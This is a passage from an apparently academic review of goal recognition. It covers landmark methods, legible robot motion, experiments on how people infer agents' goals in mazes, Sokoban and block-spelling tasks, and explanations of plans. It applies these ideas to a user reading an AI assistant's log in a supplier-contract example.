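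Landmarks apply to wasteful plans as well as efficient ones, since no plan can avoid them. They are also quick to use because the program doesn't need to compute a new plan for every goal. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, the landmark methods never took more than a second, while Ramírez and Geffner's two methods took up to about 25 seconds and 1,200 seconds. But reaching a landmark for one goal doesn't rule out the others. For example, a robot that has entered column 1 can still turn back towards A.

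In *The More the Merrier?!*, Gusmao, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2020) tested both landmark methods on problems from 14 planning domains. The table gives each method's averages when the program used every landmark it could find.

| Share of actions observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of landmarks: true goal among those returned | 63% | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99.6% |
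| Average number of goals returned | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Same method, also returning goals within a 10% margin of the best | 89% | 97% | 99% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Average number of goals returned | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| More weight for rarer landmarks: true goal among those returned | 57% | 77% | 85% | 93% | 99% |
| Average number of goals returned | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

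These tests count an answer as correct if the true goal is among the goals returned, even if there are several. The 89% at the lowest level is less impressive than it looks because the program returned more than three goals on average. Pereira and colleagues attribute the weaker results at 30% and below to the small number of landmarks among the observed actions. Two domains with few candidate goals were exceptions in their own tests.

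More landmarks did not always help. One extraction method found about 21 landmarks per problem instead of 37, but its accuracy with 10% of the actions observed was slightly higher, at 67% compared with 63%. Gusmao and colleagues conclude that how informative landmarks are can matter more than how many there are.

False observations, such as those from a faulty sensor, reduce accuracy most when the program has few other observations. Gusmao and colleagues also tested sequences with spurious actions mixed in. The simplest method was right 48% of the time when given 25% of the plan, 73% when given half and 96% when given all of it.

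### First steps and scattered steps

The observed actions in these benchmarks are scattered over the whole plan, so 84% accuracy at the 30% level doesn't mean that a program can usually identify the goal when an agent is 30% of the way through. Suppose the robot goes up five times and then right twice. An observer who sees its first two moves, about 30% of the plan, learns nothing about whether it is going to A or B. An observer who sees two moves picked at random has a 52% chance of seeing at least one move to the right, which identifies B if the robot is efficient. That chance rises to 95% with five random moves, but is still zero with the first five.

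If the robot turned right twice at the start, its first two moves would be the better sample. If it picked one of its 21 shortest routes at random, the first two moves would be as likely to include a turn as any other two. Scattered actions make the goal easier to infer only when the actions that distinguish one goal from another tend to come late. This is probably common in tasks where the agent gathers materials that could serve several purposes and then uses them for one. The Harlow job is an example, since the letter that gives notice comes at the end.

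Kasumba and colleagues did test true plan prefixes, by giving a program the first part of each worker's moves and having it infer the goal by Bayes' rule. At the same point in the journey, the program was generally more accurate in the grids redesigned with the learned model of human behaviour than in the original ones. The same share of a plan can therefore reveal more or less about the goal depending on the surroundings. However, the program made its inferences with the same model that the researchers had used to design the most successful grids. The experiment also didn't test whether people would have recognised the goals sooner, because the observer was a program.

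### Waiting or asking

An observer with a deadline may not be able to wait for a diagnostic action. *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints* (Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2014) describes a recogniser that estimates the wait from experience. Suppose a footballer was in a certain position at times 34, 35 and 36, and the recogniser could not identify his plan until time 50. The waits were 16, 15 and 14 time steps, so the next time a player is in that position, the recogniser estimates a wait of about 15.

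The recogniser asks the agent about its plan only if the expected wait runs past the deadline and no candidate is yet likely enough to act on. Fagundes and colleagues want to keep questions rare because people may answer slowly or ignore a program that asks too often. The expected wait is more useful than the worst case for this decision, but estimating it requires records of similar situations.

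### How an agent can make its goal clear

An agent can also choose its actions so that an observer will recognise the goal early. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found that this can conflict with moving as people expect. When a robot reaches for one of two objects close together, people may expect its hand to go straight to its target, but for much of that path the hand could be heading for either object. If the hand curves away from the other object, the movement is less expected but shows the goal sooner.

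In a longer article, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a score for the legibility of a path:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to time } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

Here $G^*$ is the agent's true goal, and its probability comes from the simple cost rule. The score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, weighted by $f(t)$. This function gives more weight to earlier moments, for example $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the duration of the movement.

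We can apply the score to the robot by taking the probability of B after each move, with $b = 1$ and weights that fall from 6 after the first move to 0 after the last.

| Route to B (seven moves each) | B after one move | After two | After five | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice, then up five | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Up two, right, up two, right, up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
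| Up five, then right twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The most legible route is no longer than the others, so the robot can make its goal clear without travelling farther. The second route stays closest to a straight line. An AI assistant can sometimes make its goal clear too, by reordering its steps. If the assistant in the Harlow case had looked up rival suppliers before copying the prices, the user would have had a strong clue near the top of the log, and the job would have taken no longer.

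Researchers in automated planning call this approach *transparent planning*. Pozanco and colleagues credit it to a 2018 paper by MacNally and others, and list it among the uses of a setting where goals become clear early. A transparent planner chooses actions partly for what the observer will learn from them, whereas goal recognition design changes which actions are available to every agent.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people for an online experiment that tested whether legible paths help human observers. Participants watched videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person moved towards one of two objects. Each character had one direct path and one that curved away from the other object. Some participants drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal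 and named it. A wrong answer scored 0, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came.

Curved paths scored 6.75 on average and direct paths 5.73, while guessing at random times would have scored about 2.5. These scores are direct evidence about goal identification because participants had to commit to an answer. However, participants rated the direct paths as closer to what they had expected, by an average of 0.8 points, a small effect.

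HERB was an exception, because people found its curved path at least as expected as its direct one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would have to go around the other object to avoid knocking it over. Another expected HERB to grasp the bottle from above. A robot that calculates legibility from the wrong idea of what people expect may therefore choose a path that is less clear than it should be.

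Legibility may also help people work with a robot. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that a person and a robot did together. The results suggested that such motion improved performance and made people more comfortable with the robot or more trusting of it. But higher trust doesn't show that people identified the goal correctly.

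### When legibility has a cost

On the open grid, every order of the same seven moves is equally long, but an obstacle can change this. Suppose a shelf covers the six squares in columns 1 and 2 and rows 1 to 3. The robot can still reach B in seven moves by going up four squares before it turns right. With $b = 1$, the observer gives B a probability of 0.88 after the fifth move. If the robot instead goes right three squares at the start and passes the shelf on the far side, the journey takes nine moves, but the probability of B reaches 0.88 after the second move and 0.98 after the third. The robot travels two extra squares, and the observer reaches 0.88 three moves sooner. Whether the longer route is worthwhile depends on what she would do with the extra time.

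Making a path more legible can also reduce its safety margin. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated paths for a robot that had to avoid an obstacle on its way to one of two goals. The more they optimised the path for legibility, the closer it came to the obstacle, because the obstacle was on the side that distinguished the goals.

A robot can also exaggerate its motion so much that people stop understanding it. On the grid, going past B's column doesn't make B any more probable. In Dragan and Srinivasa's example, however, costs depend on the square of the speed, so a wider curve always makes the true goal more probable according to the formula, and the calculation can keep producing wider curves. In Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), *Generating Legible Motion*, people recognised goals better as the motion became more legible, but only up to a point. Beyond it, the motion confused them and they became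 less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

The formula doesn't account for this because it compares only the goals on its list. People can also conclude that the robot is doing something else, and in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments they were significantly more likely to believe this when the path was very inefficient. The researchers therefore limit how inefficient the path can be and look for the most legible path within that limit. They tested paths with people and set the limit at the point where more exaggeration starts to make the goal less clear.

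Some goals leave no room for exaggeration. When Dragan and Srinivasa placed one goal between two others, the most legible path to the middle one was direct, because a curve to either side would have suggested a different goal. Similarly, a robot going to C on the grid does best to go straight up, because a sideways move would point towards A or B.

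## How well do people infer an agent's goal?

In simple settings, people's judgements of an agent's goal come close to what Bayes' rule would give. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people from MIT's subject pool short animations of a dot moving through a maze. The maze was a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C and a wall extending up from the bottom edge, which in some versions had a gap in it.

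The researchers told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal, and that aliens could go through gaps but not through walls. The dot left a trail, so participants didn't have to remember its path. Each of the 99 animations paused before the dot reached its goal, for example after 3, 7 or 11 steps. Participants then picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were relative to it.

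When the wall was solid, the dot had to go around it to reach either A or B, and people rated these two goals about equally likely until it had passed the wall and turned. When the wall had a gap that gave a shortcut to B, people rated B lower while the dot was still on its way around, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models of the agent. In the first, the agent has a single fixed goal. In the second, it can change its goal along the way, and in the third, it can make a stop before its final goal. The last model leaves out most of the path and predicts that the agent is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements in three experiments. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

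| Model of the agent | Goal judged during the journey | Goal judged afterwards | Route predicted from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | -0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One stop allowed on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move model did well in the first experiment because all four models give similar ratings for most of the animations. They differ when the latest moves fit two goals but the earlier ones don't fit both. After the dot had gone around a wall with a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest moves suited both. The last-move model gave the two nearly equal ratings. Similarly, if the robot on the open grid moves up three squares, right one and up one more, then with $b = 1$ the probability of B is 0.88 given the whole path but 0.5 given only the last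 move.

People also revised their judgments faster than the fixed-goal model predicted. Suppose the robot moves up three squares, right one, and then back left one. If its goal is fixed, the two sideways moves cancel out and the probability of B returns to 0.5. If instead the robot has a one-in-four chance after each move of picking its goal afresh, with A and B equally likely, the step back raises the probability of A to 0.67, because the robot may have switched goals. A one-in-four chance also best fitted people's ratings in the first experiment.

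In the second experiment, 16 people saw the path and then rated which goal the dot "had in mind" at an earlier point. They were less certain than people who had judged the goal during the journey, and more willing to infer that it had changed. Baker and colleagues suggest that judging a goal in hindsight may be harder. The researchers had also told these participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have led them to expect erratic behaviour.

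The third experiment tested whether 23 people would infer a stop that was not marked on the screen. They saw an alien's complete journeys to one goal and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. They expected it to repeat a detour if the detour was long and the alien had made it from several different places. A single small deviation had less effect, since it could easily be chance.

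These correlations compare people's judgements with a model's, not with the agent's real goal, so they don't measure how often people were right. Averaging the ratings also hides individual mistakes.

### One step in Sokoban

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a single action changes people's judgement. They recruited 100 people online, who first solved Sokoban puzzles and then inferred another player's goal on the same maps. The researchers excluded five people whose times or step counts in the solving phase were repeatedly abnormal.

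Each map in the second phase had two possible destinations for a box, A and B, and on some maps the player could not reach one of them. Participants answered on a six-point scale from "very confident A" to "very confident B", which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 to 1. They judged each of 20 maps once before the player had moved and twice after it had made three moves. The first two moves were forced, so the third, the key step, was the first real choice. The two versions of these moves differed in either the direction of the key step or the pause before it.

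| Type of map, and the goal rated | Confidence before any move | Confidence after the key step |
|---|---|---|
| Direction varied: the solvable goal | 0.56 | 0.81 if the step pointed to it, 0.24 if it pointed to the other goal |
| Pause varied: the easier goal | 0.69 | 0.86 after a short pause, 0.75 after a long one |
| Pause varied: the goal with only one good path | 0.50 | 0.58 after a short pause, 0.56 after a long one |

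People's average confidence therefore differed by 0.57 depending on the direction of one step. Once they had seen that step, it hardly mattered to them whether a goal was solvable.

Bayes' rule gives a rough comparison for this shift. When participants solved the puzzles themselves, 88% made the expected move. If that figure held for both goals on every map, a step towards the solvable goal should have raised its probability from 0.56 to 0.90, and a step towards the other goal should have lowered it to 0.15. People's average estimates moved in the right direction, but not as far. Individual participants may not all have been cautious, because a few confident wrong answers would also pull the average towards the middle.

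### The preference for easy goals

Before seeing the agent move, participants favoured a solvable goal over an unsolvable one in 61% of their responses. They may have been favouring the easier goal rather than the solvable one. On maps with one easy goal and one hard one, they leaned towards the easy goal whether or not the hard one was solvable.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced these starting judgements with a simple formula for the prior:

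$$P(A) = \frac{s_B}{s_A + s_B}, \quad s_G = 5 + \min(26,\, c(G))$$

Here $c(G)$ is the number of moves in the shortest plan for a goal, and an unsolvable goal counts as 26 moves away. If one destination is 5 moves away and the other 15, their difficulty scores are 10 and 20, so the nearer one starts with a probability of 0.67. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's average judgements on the 20 maps.

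Preferring easy goals is reasonable if agents often choose them. The preference can mislead an observer when the early actions fit several goals, because those actions give no reason to revise it. If renewing the Harlow contract takes fewer steps than finding a new supplier, a user with this preference would start out thinking that renewal was the more likely goal. Seeing the assistant copy the prices would not change her confidence, because copying them fits both goals.

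### What a pause adds

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023) use a Sokoban example in *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* to show how thinking time can be evidence of a player's goal. The player's moves so far lie on the best route to two destinations. The first requires a single push to the left, and the second requires pushing the box away and then back again. If the player stops to think, the second destination becomes more likely, because a single push doesn't need much thought. They argue that a pause could even reverse an inference from actions. Someone who follows the shortest path to one place and then hesitates where the way ahead is obvious may be going somewhere else.

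Their model assumes that an agent thinks longer when its two best moves are almost equally good. One version estimates the thinking time from

$$I = \frac{v_1}{(1 + \beta)\,v_2 - v_1}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the costs of reaching the goal by the best and second-best moves, and $\beta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. After three moves up, the robot on the grid is at (0,3). If its goal is C, straight ahead at (0,5), going up costs 2 in total and any other move costs 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives about 0.8. If its goal is B, going up and going right both cost 4, and the formula gives 10. A long pause at this point should therefore count against C, which the moves alone favour in some of the calculations.

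People made little use of this kind of evidence in the later Sokoban study. On maps where one goal had two good paths and the other had one, a long pause should have suggested that the player was choosing between the two paths. But confidence in the goal with one path was 0.58 after a short pause and 0.56 after a long one. The pause mattered more on maps with an easy goal and a hard one, where confidence in the easy goal was 0.86 after a short pause and 0.75 after a long one. Even the lower figure was above the 0.69 recorded before any move, so the move itself seems to have influenced people more than the pause before it.

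People may have been right to treat the two kinds of pause differently. When participants solved the puzzles themselves, they thought at the key step for 2.8 seconds on average when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard. They averaged 5.9 seconds when there was one good path and 6.8 seconds when there were two, so a pause was much weaker evidence of a choice between paths than of a hard goal.

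Zhang and colleagues then tested 15 models of the observer, combining three priors with five ways of calculating the likelihood. The model closest to people's answers used the preference for easy goals and a planner with limited foresight, and ignored thinking time. Adding thinking time didn't improve the model overall, because it helped on the maps with an easy goal but made predictions worse on the other two types. Ramírez and Geffner's method of calculating the likelihood matched people's answers much less closely. It assumes the player has worked out the whole route, but the participants seemed to expect a player who plans along the way, as most of them had done.

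### Which actions people point to

A person who has inferred a goal can usually say which action gave it away. *Weight of evidence* is a statistical measure of how strongly an action favours one goal over another. In its usual form, it is the logarithm of a ratio of likelihoods:

$$w(a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid G, \text{earlier actions})}{P(a \mid G', \text{earlier actions})}$$

An action's weight is zero if the action is equally likely under goals $G$ and $G'$, positive if it is more likely under $G$, and negative if it is more likely under $G'$. If the two goals have equal priors, the sum of the weights of all the actions is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior probability of $G$ to that of $G'$.

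Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, use the measure to explain a program's conclusions. Their system answers "why this goal?" with the observed action that has the highest score. It answers "why not that one?" with the observed action that has the lowest score, and adds what the agent would have done at that point if it had been pursuing the other goal.

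Their score is the logarithm of the posterior ratio after each action, so it is a running total. Suppose the robot moves up three squares, right two and up one. With $b = 1$, the total in favour of B over A is 0 after the first three moves, then 2, 4 and 4. Individually, the last three moves add 2, 2 and 0. The final move up therefore scores as highly as the second move to the right, although it adds no evidence about whether the goal is A or B.

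Before building the system, Alshehri and colleagues studied how people explain a goal they have recognised. They showed each of 36 people 18 Sokoban clips that stopped partway through the player's plan. Participants rated how likely each goal was and then explained why they chose some goals, why they rejected others, or both. The researchers kept 828 of the 864 explanations and sorted their contents into categories. They also categorised the contents of 132 predictions by expert commentators on matches of StarCraft, a strategy game.

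People most often mentioned objects and places. They also often said what the agent would do next, and nearly as often cited one observed action or situation as the main evidence for its goal. One participant, for example, noticed that the agent had stood directly above a box and concluded that it was about to push the box down to goal 2, using this one detail to represent the whole path. When the agent's behaviour fitted none of the goals well, participants tended to talk about what might still happen.

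In Sokoban, people who explained why they had rejected a goal also cited moves that counted against it. The StarCraft commentators did not do this, possibly because they had little time. Live explanations may therefore leave out evidence against other goals even when the speaker has noticed it.

Alshehri and colleagues tested whether the system chooses the same actions as people. They gave three graduate students 15 Sokoban scenarios, each with the goal the program had inferred. The students marked the one or two actions that were most important for answering "why?" and did the same for "why not?". The system fully agreed with their combined answers in 11 scenarios for "why?" and 14 for "why not?".

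In one scenario where the students and the system disagreed, the students answered both questions with the player's second move, which took the player away from the rival goals. The system chose a later move that put the player in position to push both boxes to the inferred destinations. When the researchers showed the students both explanations, all three preferred the system's. Their original answer suggests that people sometimes remember the action that first distinguished the goals rather than the one after which the evidence was strongest, but three students are too few to establish this.

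Alshehri and colleagues then tested the explanations on 65 people, who watched six Sokoban clips and predicted the player's goals. Those who received explanations scored significantly higher than those who did not. They also rated the program as more reliable and safer, but the differences in their confidence in it and in how predictable they found it could easily have been due to chance. Because both groups saw the program's own answer, the prediction scores can't show whether the explanations helped people understand the player or simply persuaded them to accept that answer.

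### Naming a goal without a list

Participants in the mazes and in Zhang's puzzles chose from goals marked on the screen. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) instead asked 100 people to work out, without a list of options, which word an agent was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities in each of the 16 scenarios. Participants watched several moves at a time, typed as many guesses as they liked, and could delete guesses they no longer believed. The researchers paid less for a correct answer if it was one of many guesses, to discourage people from listing every possible word.

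Nobody could consider hundreds of words after every move, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people use the blocks to think of a few words and then test these against the agent's actions. Suppose the agent has put I on top of N and K, and an observer thinks of "pink". If the agent then puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely. The letters could still form the word, but an agent trying to spell it would have had no reason to cover the P.

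The researchers wrote a program based on this idea that keeps only a few guesses at a time. After each action, it adds words that would complete the letters already stacked, uses inverse planning to check how well each guess explains the agent's moves, and drops the poorer ones. They compared its guesses with people's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The program scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and did best when it kept two guesses. A model that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and one that only completed partial words scored 0.30 to 0.32. The differences are small and all the scores are low, so the experiment favours this account but doesn't show that it describes people closely.

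In scenarios where the stacked letters suggested words that the agent's moves had made unlikely, people were considerably more accurate than the model that only completed partial words. They evidently considered whether the agent's moves made sense for each word. But the agent's first moves could still mislead them. In one scenario, these moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and people still gave both words high probability later. The program did too, because a method that keeps few guesses can be slow to find a better one.

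Some participants never changed their guesses, and others added new ones without deleting any. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took this to mean that these participants had misunderstood the instructions, and excluded 175 of the 800 sets of answers. Some of those people may have understood the instructions but not given up their first ideas. If so, the remaining data make people look more flexible than they are.

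In the Harlow case, seeing last year's contract could mislead the user the way the first blocks misled these participants. She might guess that the goal is renewal and keep that guess through the later steps.

### Agents that seem to have no goal

*Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also let people describe goals in their own words, but the agents were still learning their tasks. In a first study, nine people watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake on a small grid and said aloud what they thought was happening. Some named goals the program did not have. One inferred that it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its training rewards didn't include safety.

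In a second study, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots. One had to clean up dirt without breaking the furniture, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table. Three videos of each robot showed the early, middle and late stages of its learning. After each video, participants wrote what goals they thought the robot had, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

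Most of the goals they described fell into three groups: the task itself, such as finding the dirt; doing it well, such as cleaning quickly; and learning about the robot's surroundings. Hardly anyone mentioned the learning goal for the final videos, in which the robots behaved more consistently.

Other participants saw no goal. One wrote, "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind". Hilpert and colleagues had told everyone the robot's objectives and how its rewards worked before the videos began, and their question implied that the robot had goals. These participants therefore knew the intended goal but still didn't see it in the robot's behaviour. They may have been right, since a program early in its training can act almost at random, whatever its designers want it to learn.

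The study counted kinds of statement without scoring them as right or wrong, so it can't show how well people identify a learning agent's goal. Participants also already knew the intended goal, so the study is even weaker evidence of what they would have inferred without being told. It does show that some people are willing to answer "none", an option that neither the mazes nor the Sokoban maps offered.

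### From puzzles to software agents

People will probably reason about software much as they reason about dots and players. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which babies of six to 12 months expected even simple moving shapes to take efficient routes to their goals. Hilpert's participants readily described programs as wanting and remembering things. A user reading an assistant's log will therefore probably look for a goal that would make its steps efficient, point to one or two steps as proof, and favour the first goal that comes to mind.

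It is much less certain that this reasoning leads her to the right goal, because that depends on how much effort the agent's actions take. On a grid, anyone can see which moves are wasteful, but in an office the user may judge by how much effort the work would take a person. A colleague who read 400 old invoices by hand would almost certainly want something from them, and would probably be looking for overcharges. A program may read all 400 in a few seconds as routine background for renewing the contract. If the user counts the reading as two units of wasted effort under renewal and none under a refund claim, the simple cost rule with $b = 1$ gives the refund claim a probability of 0.88 and renewal 0.12. If the reading takes the program almost no effort, both probabilities should stay at 0.5.

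Pauses are the cue that transfers least well from Sokoban to assistants. A Sokoban player who waits is probably thinking, but an assistant may wait because a website is slow or because another program is using the same computer. The user could treat the delay as evidence of a difficult goal only if she knew the assistant had spent the time planning.

Observers probably still tend to infer easy goals when someone else assigns the agent's work, but they have less reason to. A Sokoban player might avoid a hard destination if it had the choice, but an assistant told to find a cheaper supplier isn't more likely to renew the current contract just because renewing is easier.

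The size of the effects also depends on the task. In Sokoban, a step towards the solvable goal raised people's confidence in that goal from 0.56 to 0.81, which is what Bayes' rule would give if the step were about 3.3 times as likely under that goal as under the other. With ten equally likely goals, a step that favoured one over each of the others by the same factor would raise that goal's probability to only 0.27. An observer who considers only two of the ten may therefore be too confident.

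## What do the plans an agent did not take reveal?

An observer can overlook some of an agent's possible actions, as well as some of its possible goals. She may then misjudge a step even if she saw it clearly, because whether a step is evidence for a goal depends on what else the agent could have done.

Suppose the robot starts on the bottom edge of its grid, with a crate on the square directly above it, so it can leave only by the west or east exit. It moves east. An observer who believes the west exit is shut learns nothing about the goal from this move, since the robot would have had to move east to reach A too. She still gives each goal a probability of 0.5. An observer who knows the west exit is open gives B a probability of 0.88, by the simple cost rule with $b = 1$, because moving east has made the journey to A two moves longer.

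If an observer thinks the exit is equally likely to be open or shut, the posterior of B should fall between its values for an open exit and a shut one. If the exit is open, a robot going to B moves east with probability 0.88 and a robot going to A with probability 0.12. If it is shut, both must move east. Averaging the two cases, the probability of moving east is 0.94 for a robot going to B and 0.56 for one going to A, so the posterior of B is $0.94/(0.94 + 0.56)$, or about 0.63.

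The same applies to the Harlow contract. Suppose Harlow had already offered lower prices, which the assistant could have accepted with a one-line reply. The copied prices should then suggest that the assistant is doing something other than renewing, but only to a user who knows about the offer.

### Learning from rejected options

Psychologists have studied how people infer what someone likes from the options that person passed up. *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) gives the example of a friend who saw a comedy. Whether this means he likes comedies in general probably depends on what else was playing.

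The calculation resembles inverse planning. The friend picks each available option with a probability proportional to $e^u$, where $u$ is how much he values it. Suppose he either values comedies two units more than other films or has no preference, and both are equally likely at first. If the cinema was showing one comedy and one thriller, his choice of a comedy raises the probability that he likes comedies from 0.5 to 0.64. With one comedy and three thrillers, it rises to 0.74. If every film was a comedy, it stays at 0.5.

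*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people reason backwards from choices in this way. Participants saw 47 choices made by other people and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item. Their rankings agreed with the predictions of a model that inverts a decision-making process. This suggests that people can take account of rejected options when they can see them, but it doesn't show that the participants were right about what anyone liked.

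An agent has not always rejected the options it didn't take. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who study how programs can learn people's preferences from past choices, point out that people often have false beliefs or plan badly. If a robot doesn't use the west exit because its map wrongly shows it as shut, it has not rejected that exit. Similarly, if an assistant has no permission to write to other suppliers, the user can't infer anything from its not writing to them.

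### People seldom supply the missing alternatives

Missing alternatives would matter less if observers could think of them unprompted. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied a similar problem using branching diagrams, called fault trees, of the reasons a car might fail to start. If a tree leaves out flat batteries, for example, a careful reader should give more weight to causes it doesn't show.

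People mostly failed to make this kind of adjustment. According to the abstract of *Fault Trees*, participants were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. Adding detail had only small effects, but participants judged a branch more important when the researchers split it into two. The experiment measured how people judged the causes of a fault, not an agent's goal.

How an observer lists candidate goals could mislead her in the same way. If the user gives equal priors to renewing with Harlow and changing supplier, changing supplier has a prior probability of 0.5. If she lists two possible new suppliers separately and gives all three goals equal priors, the probability of changing supplier rises to 0.67, although she has learned nothing new about the assistant.

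*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports that people also rarely think of alternatives to what an AI agent has done. In one example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher checks its steps against the website and finds nothing wrong, because the price is correct for residents. Seeing the price for non-residents would have revealed the agent's assumption.

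Their experiment used an agent that analyses data. Each of the 48 participants considered two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one about fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses based on choices by human experts, with results ranging from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw only the analysis with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw either all nine analyses or the three with the lowest, middle and highest results.

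Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses. The researchers measured reliance as the weight that people gave to an extreme result:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{final belief} - \text{initial belief}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{initial belief}}$$

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the result, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. The table gives the estimated differences, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

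| Measure | Several analyses compared with one | Nine compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | -0.28 (-0.41 to -0.15) | -0.08 (-0.25 to 0.10) |
| Distance of final belief from the middle result, in standard units | -0.95 (-1.78 to -0.10) | -0.45 (-1.66 to 0.77) |
| Seconds spent on the results | +138 (103 to 173) | +26 (-64 to 115) |
| Mental effort due to the task's complexity, on a scale from 1 to 9 | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (-0.56 to 1.24) |
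| Mental effort due to the presentation, same scale | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (-0.77 to 0.97) |

Seeing several analyses reduced the weight participants gave to an extreme result (standardised effect -0.63) and their distance from the middle result (-0.38). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the first reduction very large and the second large. However, participants hardly widened the range of answers they considered plausible, even though the analyses they saw disagreed about the direction of the effect.

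Part of the benefit comes from the design, because the single analysis was always an extreme one, chosen to test whether people would anchor on it. If it had been the middle one, participants could have ended near the middle without seeing any alternatives. The researchers also excluded weights below -0.5 or above 1.5, which they had not planned to do.

Showing nine analyses seems to have been little better than showing three, but the experiment was too small to be sure. Every range in the last column includes zero, so showing nine could have been noticeably better or slightly worse.

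When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative, such as another variable to control for. Ten more wanted to change the variables or the statistical model but didn't say how. One said that suitable methods did not come to mind easily. The participants knew some statistics but were not experts, and an experienced analyst might have thought of more alternatives.

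Not everyone used the alternatives well. Some participants became less certain or settled on the middle result, but others looked for the one correct analysis, and one chose the analysis closest to what they already believed. About two-thirds of participants preferred the display with several analyses.

This experiment measured reliance and beliefs about the data, and participants already knew what question the agent was trying to answer. It therefore shows that alternatives can reveal an agent's hidden assumptions, but it doesn't show whether they help people identify the agent's goal.

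### Explaining what each choice rules out

Listing every plan soon becomes impractical, but an explanation can describe a whole plan space by the conflicts between goals. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so no plan achieves all three goals, and the parent has to give up one of those two.

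A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan could achieve the rest if the parent dropped any one of them. A *minimal correction set* is a smallest set of goals to drop so that some plan can achieve all the others. Here, dinner and the match form the only minimal unsolvable subset, so either one alone is a minimal correction set.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested whether such explanations help people find better plans. When a user asks why the plan doesn't do something, their program tells her what she would have to give up to do it. For example, if she asks why she can't go shopping before sports, it answers that she couldn't then take her child to music school. If she wouldn't have to give up anything, it tells her that she can add the activity.

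Researchers recruited 100 people for each of three planning tasks, and half of each group could ask questions. The tasks were about a parent's afternoon, package deliveries and a Mars rover. The afternoon task had 13 optional goals, which allow 8,192 combinations, but only 25 minimal conflicts. Participants received a bonus for including goals with a higher total value.

Participants who could ask questions had higher average scores in all three tasks. In the family task, the difference was statistically significant throughout the half-hour. In the delivery task, it became significant after 15 minutes, when the group without explanations was making slower progress. In the rover task, which had 102 minimal conflicts, the difference was not significant.

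The three results are not independent, because about three-quarters of the participants did at least two tasks. The researchers also removed people from the explanation group who had asked no questions. This could have left that group more motivated, which would make the explanations look more useful than they were. The study measured both task success and participants' opinions of the explanations, which they rated 6 out of 7 for helpfulness on average.

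When people who had no explanations were asked what they would have liked explained, 16% of their answers concerned conflicts between goals and 14% concerned what actions were possible, such as whether a truck could leave a package somewhere for another truck to collect. An observer needs the same information to judge whether the agent passed up an easier plan.

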